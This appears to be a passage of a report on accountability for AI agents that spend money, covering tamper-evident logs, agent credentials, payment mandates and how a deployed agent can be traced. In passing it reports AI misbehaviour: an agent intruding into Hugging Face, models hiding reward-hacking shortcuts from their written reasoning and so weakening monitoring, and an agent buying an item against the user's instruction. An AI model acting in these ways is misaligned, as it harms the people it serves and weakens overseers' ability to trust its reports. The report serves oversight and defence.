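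The person who alters the entry can hide the change if she can also recalculate and replace all the later values, because the new chain will be consistent. To prevent this, someone outside her control must hold a copy of the latest value. If the company's accountant received 703 after the third order, a log that now ends in 679 cannot be the original. The accountant needs only that short value, which reveals nothing useful about what the company bought.

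The accountant's copy protects only the entries logged before it was sent. If the company sends a value every midnight, someone has until the next midnight to rewrite that morning's orders or delete the last few. Sending a value every few minutes leaves much less time. The accountant must also be independent. If the agent provider stores both the log and the only copy of the latest value, the chain doesn't protect the company from the provider.

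A hash chain also can't detect an event that nobody recorded. If an agent places ten orders and only nine are logged, the chain will still pass its checks. It will also pass if an entry was false when it was first written. The company can find missing entries by comparing the log with records that other people keep, such as a bank statement showing ten payments. It can also set up the software to block each order until the entry has been written, but this fails if the agent has another way to pay, such as a card saved in a web browser.

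### Agent identifiers and delegated credentials

The "agent 14" and "credential 88" in the sample entry help trace an action only if nobody else can use them. Many companies would find it easiest to give the agent an employee's password, but then the merchant's records, and probably the company's own, would show that the employee placed ten orders. To avoid this, the agent needs its own identity and separate proof of what someone has authorised it to do.

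For the toner agent, the process could work as follows.

1. The company registers the agent under a unique identifier and records the head of purchasing as its accountable owner.
2. The agent's software receives a secret cryptographic key, which works only in the computing environment where the company runs the agent. A thief who copies the key cannot use it elsewhere.
3. The head of purchasing signs in under her own name and grants the agent limited authority: office supplies, $500 an order, $5,000 a day, until six o'clock this evening.
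4. The company's identity system issues a credential. This is a short digital document, signed by the system, that contains the owner's identity, the agent's identity, the limits and the expiry time.
5. The agent presents the credential with each order. The purchasing software checks the signature, the expiry time and the limits, and rejects an order that fails any of them.
6. The software writes the credential's number in the log. If something goes wrong, the head of purchasing cancels the credential, and the next order fails.

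When an agent acts "on behalf of" someone through delegation, the records show both the agent and the person whose authority it used. This kind of delegation builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets an app read someone's online calendar, for example, without learning their password.

The credential does not improve the agent's decisions, and all ten toner orders would pass the check in step 5. But an investigator could trace any of them to the head of purchasing in minutes and see that she had authorised up to $5,000 of supplies that day. Cancelling the credential is also a more reliable way to stop the agent than asking it to stop.

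In May 2026, Singapore convened an international group of researchers, AI companies and officials to agree on priorities for AI safety. Their report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including traceable identity. According to the report, an agent's identifier should let others check whom they are dealing with, let investigators attribute an action afterwards, and help people intervene when an agent malfunctions. Like IMDA's framework, the report recommends credentials that are narrow, time-limited and impossible for the agent to pass on.

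The group divides the work as follows. It uses "agent developer" for the company that builds the agent, here the agent provider.

| Party | Duty for identity | In the toner case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supply verifiable information about the model's origin and abilities, and announce significant changes | Tell the provider when a new model version replaces the old one |
| Agent provider | Build the systems that issue credentials, and let agents carry proof of who authorised them and for what | Make steps 3 to 5 possible |
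| Deployer | Set the identity rules, manage credentials from issue to cancellation, and check the agent again when it or its model changes | Decide who may grant authority, how much and for how long |
| Cloud platform | Provide secure environments to which credentials are tied | Make a stolen key useless elsewhere |

Under a related principle on auditability, the agent provider builds the logging system and a way for users to see what the agent did for them. The deployer configures the logs, protects them from tampering and monitors them for problems. This division fits the toner case fairly well, because the provider knows which events its software can capture, while only the company knows that ten toner orders in a morning are far too many.

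The division is less helpful when one party's work depends on another's. The company cannot recheck its agent after an unannounced model change. If the provider never built a way to limit credentials to office supplies, the company can only grant broad authority or none. The principles are also voluntary, so the company would have to put them into its contracts.

In the United States, NIST is working on how such credentials should work in practice. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to apply existing identity standards, including OAuth, to agents. The project would link agents to specific users and actions to specific agents, and track where an agent's instructions and data came from.

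The NIST paper is a draft, but a company deploying an agent already has to answer many of its questions. These include whether an agent's identity should last for years or for a single task, how the agent proves that it may take a particular action, and how the company can make its logs tamper-proof and tie each action to a human authorisation so firmly that the person cannot later deny it. A hash chain helps with tampering, but it cannot show whether the head of purchasing granted the authority in step 3 or someone else did so from her unlocked laptop.

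NIST also plans to start with agents inside organisations, where one company controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. The toner agent is such an outsider to the merchant. Some agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, already sign their web requests so that a site can verify where they came from. The signature identifies the service behind the request, but not necessarily the customer the agent is shopping for.

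The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a November 10, 2026 conference talk on NIST's next steps, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans to publish a practical guide with worked examples. Until then, companies can combine existing standards, but they can't point to a finished NIST guide to show that they chose well.

### Binding the agent to a person and its code

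An ordinary cryptographic key proves only that the sender of a message had the key. It does not show who was operating the agent or whether someone had altered its program. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove both.

In one example, an agent buys a laptop from a merchant's agent. The owner first stores biometric data, such as features of her face, in the agent's configuration, and the agent checks anyone who tries to operate it against that data. She then registers the agent on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and no single party can quietly rewrite. Anyone can look up which registered user an agent belongs to. The user passes an identity check first, but a cryptographic technique lets her prove that she passed without publishing her name.

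The design's most original feature is an identifier computed from the agent's program, much as a hash value is computed from a log entry. When the agent deals with a merchant, it supplies a credential listing its permissions and a "zero-knowledge proof", which shows that the registered program produced the result but keeps the program's private contents hidden. If a criminal replaced the program with one that sends laptops to his own address, the proof would fail. Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that checking a proof takes milliseconds.

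They argue that every agent should be bound to a person or organisation, because AI has no legal standing and the law of agency attributes an agent's actions to its principal. That is also the reason for naming an accountable owner. They add evidence that a merchant can check without trusting the company that runs the agent.

The proposal would not have prevented or excused the toner orders, because the correct program ran under its correct owner and still bought ten times too much. A face scan at 09:00 shows that the head of purchasing started the agent, but not that she considered its second order at 09:14. The identifier comes from the code, so each software update would require a new one, and some agents change every week. If the agent uses a model on another company's servers, a proof about the agent's own program does not by itself show which model answered. The scheme is most useful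 against impersonation and substituted code, which are serious risks when strangers' agents trade with each other but less serious inside a single company.

### Finding the account behind an unknown agent

Identifiers and credentials help only if the agent has them. Suppose a merchant receives thousands of bogus orders from an agent with no identifier. The merchant cannot tell which account is behind them. The model vendor, which runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it, has the account details but cannot see the orders.

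In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed odd behaviour in one of its own tests. The source became clear only when the two investigations were connected. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene.

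Chocron and colleagues propose to close this gap with planted markers. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a unique reference code on a page that the agent is about to read. The agent passes the page's text to its model, so the code ends up in the vendor's logs. The body notes the time and asks vendors to search for the code in sessions active within a few minutes of that time. A match identifies an account, which the vendor can warn, restrict or suspend.

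Searching for planted codes works very well when the operator isn't hiding, as with a careless company that has lost control of its agent. The search found every code that researchers planted in conversations and in the server responses of a hacking exercise. The main difficulty is getting the code to the model, because many agents shorten web pages before the model reads them. Simple clean-up tools kept almost all of the visible codes whose results the paper shows. When another language model shortened the page, each of those codes remained more than 60 percent of the time.

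An operator who expects to be traced can easily remove an odd-looking code. For such operators, the researchers plant a combination of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and choice of subject, or a page's purpose and layout. Many sessions share any one of these features, but few have all of them at once. Trained classifiers then search the vendor's logs for the combination.

The researchers tested this on simulated conversations, real web pages and an agent solving 15 hacking exercises. They planted five features each time and counted a match if the classifier found at least four, or at least three in the conversations.

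| Test | Marked sessions detected | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The detection rates are impressive, but the false matches matter more in practice. If 10,000 sessions were active during the search period, a 10.6 percent false-match rate would list about 1,060 innocent sessions alongside the right one. Under a stricter setting that required six of seven planted features, the classifier wrongly matched only 0.23 percent of unmarked web pages, or about 23 in 10,000, but it found only 76.7 percent of the marked ones. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list for people to investigate, not an identification.

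The method may perform somewhat worse outside the laboratory. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The false-match rate for the hacking exercises comes from only 150 sessions, so a single error changes it by about 0.7 percentage points. The researchers did not test the method on a vendor's live systems.

Evasion also worked better in conversations than on web pages. When an operator trying to avoid detection knew the full list of possible features, but not which five the researchers had chosen, detection fell to 93.9 percent for web pages and 19.2 percent for conversations. Planting more features restored much of the lost detection, and evasion, though still possible, tended to damage the agent's own work.

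Its largest limitation is that it depends on a vendor's logs. An agent that runs a downloaded model on its operator's own computers leaves no session in anyone else's logs. Even for hosted models, the vendor must have kept the logs, linked them to an account and agreed to search them. Someone also has to predict which page the agent will read next. Chocron and colleagues defend the restriction to hosted models by arguing that the most capable agents mostly use them, and that even criminals have relied on them. That may become less true as downloadable models improve.

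The account may also not belong to the responsible party. If the agent provider pays for the model and serves hundreds of customers through a single account, the search would lead to the provider. The action could then be traced to the head of purchasing only if the provider's records connected the session to the toner company and the company's records connected the agent to that person.

### Written reasoning is a different kind of record

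Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which researchers call a "chain of thought". In the toner case, it might read, "The first order failed, so I will place it again." This sentence would be useful to an investigator, but it may leave out or misstate what led to the action. The model produced it, whereas the time and the amount in the entry come from software that observed the order.

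A record of the model's reasoning is still worth keeping. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI researchers in March 2025, reported that reading a model's reasoning could catch cheating on programming tasks far more effectively than watching its actions and outputs alone, and that even a weaker model could do the reading. The auditability principle from Singapore's expert group lists reasoning, rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information among the things to log.

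A training error at Google shows how a model's written reasoning can become less reliable as evidence of what it did. Models trained by rewarding good results may learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly. In one small training run, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

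If those signs fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, the number it left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about level, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and was not part of any model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models.

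*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes several accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's. Redwood warns that misleading reasoning could make deliberate misbehaviour look like an honest mistake, and that later models might also produce misleading reasoning if they learn from the affected ones. It adds that Anthropic does not rely much on written reasoning in its own risk assessments.

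Models may also need to write down less of their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any steps, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier models tested. Deciding to reorder toner takes far less thought, so a capable model could do it without leaving a written explanation.

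In *Suspicious Minds*, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not give up the ability to monitor AI in exchange for new capabilities. The danger is greatest where responsibility depends on why an agent acted, for example whether it misunderstood its instructions or worked around them. The danger is smaller where the question is who must answer for the action. The investigator can establish from ordinary records that the head of purchasing granted the authority and that the provider wrote the retry routine, even if the model wrote nothing.

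A log should therefore label reasoning as the model's own statement and keep it separate from observed facts. An investigator can use the reasoning as a lead and check it against the saved web page, but reasoning that contains nothing suspicious does not prove that nothing was wrong.

### Privacy, cost and anonymity

Text is cheap to store. The bank's refund agent takes 10,000 actions a day, so at two kilobytes an entry its log would grow by about 7 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Saving a two-megabyte copy of a web page with every action would bring the total to about 7 terabytes a year. A bank could afford to store that much, but it is a lot to search and protect. A company can reasonably save full inputs for payments and other actions it can't undo, and keep only short entries for the rest.

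Privacy is a harder problem because the inputs that make a log useful may also be confidential. Refund requests contain customers' names, account details and sometimes information about an illness or divorce. A complete log puts all of this in one place, where a thief or curious employee can find it. Data protection law may also require the bank to delete this data, while rules on high-risk systems may require the bank to keep certain logs for months.

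Hash values partly solve this problem. The bank can store the customer's message separately and put only its hash in the log. When it later deletes the message, the chain remains intact, and the log still shows that the agent received something at 10:42 and refused a refund. The bank should add a random secret to each message before hashing it and delete the secret along with the message. Otherwise someone could guess a short message, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility until one matched. But after the deletion, nobody can use the log to find out why the agent refused, so the bank should keep the message until the customer has had time to complain.

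Anonymity protects people with good reasons to withhold their names, such as a patient whose agent orders medicine or a journalist whose agent collects documents. If every agent had to reveal its principal to every website, people would lose more privacy by using an agent than by browsing themselves. A website usually needs to see only a valid credential under a pseudonym, while a separate organisation holds the real name and discloses it only through a legal process. People can trust this arrangement only as far as they can trust that organisation. Lin and colleagues allow for a similar approach, in which a person can prove a single fact, such as being over 18, without revealing who she is.

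Planted markers work without everyone having to register in advance, and the vendor does not show the requester any unrelated sessions. But the vendor has to search many innocent customers' sessions to find a match, and a government could use the same method to find a dissident whose agent reads a particular page. Chocron and colleagues propose accepting requests only from authorised bodies, keeping an auditable record of each request, and requiring a review before anyone acts on a match. They also advise setting the threshold according to the consequences of an error. A vendor might send a warning based on a match with a 1 percent false-match rate, but it should have much better evidence before it closes an account or gives the police a name.

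## How do roles, limits and records apply to an agent that can spend money?

The toner agent wasted $4,800 in a morning because the company had let it pay without asking for approval. If it had only been able to fill a shopping basket, the same mistake would have produced ten unwanted draft orders. An agent's financial permission is its technical and legal authority to view accounts, propose payments, spend or move money. This permission largely determines how much the agent can lose and who should have prevented the loss.

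### Levels of financial permission

| Level | What the agent can do | The toner agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | View balances, invoices and past orders | Reports that the third floor is low on toner |
| Proposing a payment | Prepare an order that a person submits and pays for | Fills a basket and leaves it for a buyer |
| Approval of each payment | Pay once a person has approved that payment | Asks the head of purchasing before every order |
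| Spending within preset limits | Pay without asking if the order meets conditions that someone set earlier | Places orders of up to $500 each and $5,000 a day |
| Open-ended authority | Pay for anything the account can cover | Buys whatever it judges the office needs |

An agent that can only propose payments has no access to money, so a criminal who takes control of it still needs a person's help to steal any. If a person approves each payment, they see the goods, the price and the seller before the money is sent. If they set spending limits in advance instead, they decide before the agent has found anything to buy, and may never see the return policy.

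A company can mix the levels. The toner agent might buy paper on its own but ask before ordering from a new merchant.

An agent's instructions may also put it at a different level than its access does. For example, a company might tell its agent to buy only office supplies, up to $500 an order, but give it a company card with a $20,000 limit and no other controls. The agent has preset limits under its instructions, but the card gives it open-ended authority up to $20,000.

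The same mismatch can arise when an old permission remains valid after the user gives a conflicting instruction. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel describes a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using an access token the user approved weeks earlier. The retailer receives a valid token but cannot see the instruction, which stays with the agent provider.

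### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. The wallet lets OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, pay with a Visa, Mastercard or American Express card. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires a security check, so the wallet belongs at the level where a person approves each payment.

Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describes how a purchase works. A user only has to register her card one time. Whenever the agent wants to buy something, she sees what it has chosen, what it will cost and which card will pay, and approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The charge goes to the real card, but neither the agent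 nor the merchant sees its number.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) reports that her approval also creates a record of the purchase she authorised. Merchants still control returns, so the wallet does not make a non-refundable purchase refundable.

Under this arrangement, the user would probably have noticed the toner fault at the second order, when she saw another request for the same four cartridges. She would be less likely to notice a wrong product with a plausible name, especially if she approved many purchases a day.

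OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT Wallet users stop approving each purchase. It expects them to eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" by approving spending limits, categories or time periods in advance, as quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, welcomes this change because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button".

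That argument applies more strongly to a company that places hundreds of orders a day than to a household that places three a week. In the household, the person who knows best what she wanted can check each purchase in a few seconds. The company would need staff to review the orders, and they might soon start approving orders without reading them.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open set of rules for payments by agents. In April 2026 Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards, and released version 0.2, which also covers purchases made while the user is absent.

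AP2 is built on mandates, which are signed records of what a principal authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the firms that handle the payment. According to the documentation of UCP, a companion standard for the rest of the shopping process, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

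Both depend on digital signatures, which let others check who signed a document and whether anyone has changed it since. When the user is present, a purchase works as follows.

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout that lists the goods and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a wallet app. No language model may run this screen.
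3. The user reads the purchase on that screen and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to a "credential provider", such as a digital wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant checks that the user approved the current basket, then starts the payment.
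6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase and signs a payment receipt. The merchant signs a separate receipt for the order.

A hash of the merchant's signed checkout appears in both mandates. If someone swaps a $480 basket for a different one after the user approves it, the hashes no longer match and the merchant must reject the order.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so implementers must treat every agent and language model as a potential attacker. Ordinary program code must do all the checking, because hidden text on a web page cannot make it skip a limit.

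### Purchases while the user is absent

A user may want an agent to buy shoes once the price falls below $100. For purchases like this that have to wait for an event, she can sign "open" mandates, which set the conditions for buying. The agent must first tell her what it thinks she wants, and she confirms that it may buy in her absence.

The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without the agent's secret key. When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase and presents them with the open ones.

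The merchant checks the conditions on goods and sellers, and the credential provider checks those on payment, such as the maximum amount, the permitted payees and the dates. Each sees only the conditions it needs. Spending limits are in the payment mandate, so a merchant selling shoes for $80 doesn't have to learn that the user would pay up to $100. A merchant that is unsure whether its goods fit the request can require the user to return and confirm.

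| Document | Who signs it | Who checks it or receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | The agent receives it, and the merchant later checks it against the mandate |
| Open mandates | The user, through the trusted surface | Merchant for goods; credential provider and payment firms for money |
| Closed mandates | The user if present, otherwise the agent | The same parties |
| Order receipt | Merchant | Agent |
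| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Agent, credential provider and, where relevant, card network |

These documents remain as evidence in case of a dispute. The merchant or the agent may be able to supply the checkout mandate and its receipt, and the payment firms or the agent the payment mandate and its receipt. The shared hash shows that the two mandates concern the same purchase. AP2 does not specify how long anyone must keep these documents or how an investigator can obtain them, so the toner company would need to cover both in its contracts.

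This linked evidence addresses a problem Luitel raises in Fortune, which is that each company's records may be accurate without connecting the charge to the task. Luitel adds that a bill that US senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

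In the toner case, the outcome depends heavily on the type of mandate. If the head of purchasing signed an open mandate for four cartridges, AP2's rules would bar the agent from presenting it again until it received a signed rejection of the first attempt. A slow website is not a rejection, so the agent would have to wait, and the company would receive one order. But AP2 relies mainly on the agent's own software to follow this rule. The payment firms may reject a duplicate but don't have to. The documentation suggests letting ordinary code, not the language model, control the agent's key.

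A payment mandate can also be reusable, with a limit on each payment and a total budget. A budget of $5,000 would have allowed all ten payments. The budget covers the whole life of the mandate, so to set a daily limit, the company would need to issue a new mandate each day and make the old one expire. Whoever checks the budget has to keep a running total.

AP2 is also unclear about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment in cents, but the example beside the definition is 100.50. The example of a budget, 1000.00, appears to be in dollars. Someone who enters 500000 for a $5,000 budget, assuming the unit is cents, might authorise $500,000.

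### Mastercard's scheme

Mastercard developed a similar framework, Verifiable Intent, with Google. According to FStech's *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to develop open standards for agentic payments*, users authorise agents to act within clear limits and keep a verifiable record of their intent. The payments news site PYMNTS reports that a FIDO Alliance working group is developing both Verifiable Intent and AP2. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, calls the contributions a pivotal step towards a common foundation for trust.

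The schemes differ mainly in who backs them. AP2 is meant to work with any payment method and leaves others to decide disputes. Mastercard runs a card network, so it can connect its records to its own procedures. Fortune (2026) reports that Mastercard also plans to let agents buy services for a business, which is closer to what the toner company needs. In its example, a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy advertising and web services for a launch. Visa expects most purchases by agents to need the user's approval at first.

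Banks and merchants do not yet have a common way to share what a user authorised. EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, is developing one, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). It has released a draft for comment. Until payments include this information, the toner company's bank may see ten card charges without knowing that the company wanted only one.

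### How much could the purchasing agent lose?

The agent's exposure, the most it can spend before someone stops it, is:

E = min(r × a × t, C)

Here r is the number of orders a minute, a is the amount of each order, t is the number of minutes until the agent loses access, and C is the cap on total spending. Suppose a fault makes the purchasing agent place six $500 orders a minute for ten minutes.

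6 × $500 × 10 = $30,000

Every order complies with the $500 limit. With a $5,000 daily cap, the software accepts ten orders in less than two minutes and rejects the other 50. In the original toner case, the cap would have blocked the eleventh $480 order because it would have brought the total to $5,280.

| Time until the agent loses access | Exposure without a daily cap | Exposure with a $5,000 daily cap |
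|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 10 minutes | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 hour | $180,000 | $5,000 |

The cap works only if software checks it before each payment; Knight Capital's position limit had no equivalent check. The cap also resets each day, so an agent that fails on Friday afternoon and keeps running until Monday morning can spend four days' allowance, or $20,000. If the company runs three agents, each with its own $5,000 cap, a fault in their shared software could triple the daily exposure.

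Without a spending cap, the loss depends mostly on how long it takes to revoke the agent's access. Suppose an alert reaches a clerk after two minutes, but she needs another eight to find someone with authority to cancel the agent's credential. The agent spends $6,000 before the alert and $24,000 while she looks. Letting her suspend the agent herself would avoid most of the loss.

Expiry dates offer less protection than they appear to. The sample open mandates in the AP2 documentation last for one hour, and this agent could spend $180,000 in that time if a reusable mandate had no budget. The documentation recommends giving users a way to manage active mandates, but the checks it lists for merchants do not include whether the user has cancelled the mandate. The company would be safer if it could also tell its credential provider to stop issuing payment tokens, although tokens already issued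 may remain usable because AP2 makes cancelling them optional.

Revoking an agent's access does not recover the money it has spent, so the company's loss also depends on whether merchants accept returns. If the agent mistakenly spends $5,000 on ten refundable orders and each return costs $20, the company loses $200 and some staff time. If the orders are non-refundable and the goods are useless, it loses the full $5,000. A company could therefore let its agent buy refundable goods freely but require approval for non-refundable ones, even when they are cheap.

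### Principle 1.5 applied to this agent

The table shows one reasonable way to divide duties for a purchasing agent among companies and employees, based on who can operate each control. The OECD's accountability principle doesn't specify how to divide them.

| Clause | Duty for the purchasing agent | Who holds it | Control | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5(a), proper functioning | Enforce the limits and avoid duplicate orders | Agent provider | Software blocks orders over a limit and waits for a rejection before trying again | Test results and blocked orders |
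| 1.5(a), proper functioning | Choose limits that suit the task | Accountable owner | $500 an order, $5,000 a day, and approval for non-refundable goods | Signed mandates and a history of the settings |
| 1.5(a), respect for the other principles | Be able to stop the agent | Accountable owner, with authority from the deployer | Cancel the credential and stop new payment tokens | Times of the alert, the cancellation and the last payment |
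| 1.5(b), datasets | Identify the data behind a choice | Model developer for training data; agent provider for product data | Notice of model changes; saved product pages | Model version and the pages the agent read |
| 1.5(b), processes and decisions | Reconstruct each order and its authority | Agent provider builds the log; deployer keeps it | No payment until the software has written a log entry | Request, mandates, receipts and log entries |
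| 1.5(c), risk management | Test before launch and after each change | Deployer | Trial purchases and weekly samples of real orders | Test reports and the decisions that followed |
| 1.5(c), co-operation | Report faults and correct them | Deployer reports; agent provider corrects | A deadline in the contract | Fault reports and replies |
| 1.5(c), responsible business conduct | Avoid hidden conflicts of interest | Agent provider | Disclosure of payments from merchants | Commission agreements |

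The merchant and the bank do not appear, because they are not AI actors here. AP2 partly fills that gap by requiring merchants and payment firms to check mandates before they act. These checks cover only written conditions, so the owner's choice of limits still matters.

### Ten permitted orders for the wrong goods

Suppose the company has replaced its printers, and an office manager asks the agent to stock all ten floors with toner for the new ones. The agent misreads a product page and chooses cartridges that fit the old model. It drafts ten sets of open mandates, one for each floor, with a limit of $500 each. The head of purchasing sees ten lines that read "Black toner, high yield", each with a product code, and approves them all with one face scan.

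That afternoon, the agent places ten $500 orders with a clearance seller that does not accept returns. The total is $5,000, exactly the daily limit. The software works as designed, every signature is valid, and the merchant delivers what the agent ordered, but none of the cartridges fit.

| The finance director's question | Mandates and receipts | The company's own log |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the orders? | The head of purchasing, whose approval produced the signature | Shows when she signed in and approved |
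| Did the agent stay within its limits? | Yes, on each order | Yes, also on the daily total |
| Did the merchant deliver what the agent ordered? | The signed checkout lists the cartridges | The delivery notes match |
| Can the company return them? | No, if the checkout included the return policy | No, according to the saved product page |
| Which printers did the office manager mean? | No answer | Her original request, if she named the model |
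| Why did the agent choose these cartridges? | No answer | The saved pages and the model's reasoning offer leads |
| Did the seller pay the agent provider for the sale? | No answer | No answer |
| Who bears the loss? | No answer | No answer |

Investigators can quickly establish from the records that the merchant did not send the wrong parcel and the provider did not ignore a spending limit. They can then focus on how a request for toner for the new printer became a mandate for toner for the old one. The most useful evidence is the office manager's exact words, which are not a standard field in either mandate. If the company kept only the mandates, it could not tell whether the request was vague or the agent misread a clear one.

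Under the division of duties above, the head of purchasing has to explain why she let the agent buy non-refundable goods without another approval, and whether she checked the product codes. The provider has to explain why its software chose the cartridges and whether it knew of similar errors. If the office manager wrote only "toner for the printers", she has to explain why she wasn't more specific. The company should report the fault to the provider, and the provider should test whether other customers' agents make the same mistake.

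More precise mandates would help, but only partly. AP2 lets a user list the exact products that an agent may buy, and the merchant must reject any others, but the agent drafts the list. In this case the agent included the wrong code, the head of purchasing approved it, and the purchase passed the merchant's check because it matched the list. A required item entry in the mandate contains only a code and a title, so the approval screen would not necessarily show which printers the cartridge fits.

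### What a signature cannot prove

The ten signatures prove that the company authorised the orders, but not that the agent understood the request. In a similar example from Wagman, a user asks an agent to plan a family holiday for up to $5,000. The agent books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is authorised and every merchant delivers, but the family doesn't get the holiday it asked for.

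Wagman proposes mandates that record the user's spending limit along with her priorities, the trade-offs she accepts, and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2 could support that condition, because developers can define new ones if they also supply a way to check them. A merchant that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed, so at first more purchases could go back to the user for approval. That would be inconvenient, but safer than ignoring the condition.

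Some of a user's wishes are much harder to turn into checks than others. A program can check whether an order is refundable, but not whether a hotel suits a family with a toddler. It could approximate this with distance from the beach, room size and reviews, but the agent would still have to weigh them.

A signature also cannot prove that the agent served its principal's interest. Suppose two cartridges fit the new printers, one for $80 and one for $120, and the seller of the $120 one pays the agent provider a commission. The agent can choose it without breaking any limit. Wagman notes that OpenAI takes no share of purchases through ChatGPT Wallet at launch, but warns that business models change. She calls for an enforceable duty of loyalty and independent checks on whether agents follow it.

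A single purchase would rarely reveal a bias toward sellers that pay commission, because the more expensive cartridge might last longer or arrive sooner. An auditor would learn more by comparing several hundred purchases with the alternatives the agent saw at the time. If the agent regularly chose sellers that paid commission over equally good, cheaper ones, the company would have evidence worth raising with the provider. This comparison requires a record of the rejected options, which mandates and receipts do not include.

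AP2 is meant to supply evidence that helps payment networks work out who is accountable, which is a more limited aim than proving that an agent used good judgement. A card network could compare what the user signed with what the agent and merchant agreed, instead of relying on their recollections. According to AP2, enforced conditions also keep the worst possible loss "strictly bounded", even if the agent makes a poor choice.

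This is convincing for many ordinary disputes. In Luitel's shirt case, the user would have signed no mandate to buy, so a merchant following AP2 would have to refuse the order. If a merchant signed a checkout for new-printer cartridges but sent cartridges for the old printer, the signed checkout would show the merchant's mistake. A customer who approved a purchase would find it harder to deny it. Even in the wrong-goods case, nobody would need to spend weeks arguing about who placed the orders or what they cost.

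The limit on losses depends on the conditions the user approves. Those conditions still allowed the toner company to lose $5,000, and a careless mandate could allow much more. The argument is also based on the protocol's design rather than evidence from use. The documentation reports no real disputes that mandates helped to resolve, and its sample purchases use mock payment firms.

The value of the evidence also depends on who signs it. AP2 allows the agent provider to run the trusted surface and sign mandates with its own key after obtaining the user's consent. This is simpler than giving every user a credential, but the provider, a possible party to a dispute, then supplies the proof that the user agreed. One company may also be both agent provider and credential provider. A deployer with enough bargaining power could ask for a credential from an independent issuer and keep its own copies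 of everything it signs.

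## Who bears the loss when an agent spends money wrongly?

The toner company's records show who authorised ten useless orders, but not who should pay for them. Whether a company bears such a loss depends largely on its contracts. Consumers also have the protection of payment laws, which legislators wrote mostly to deal with lost cards and dishonest relatives. In late 2026, several large US banks changed their terms to make customers responsible for what AI agents do with their accounts, and it is unclear how far the law allows this.

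### Four ways to lose money

Suppose a mother asks an AI agent to buy a pushchair that suits a newborn and costs no more than $300. She gives the agent her bank password so it can pay.

| Case | What happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A criminal steals her password from the agent provider and sends himself money | $900 |
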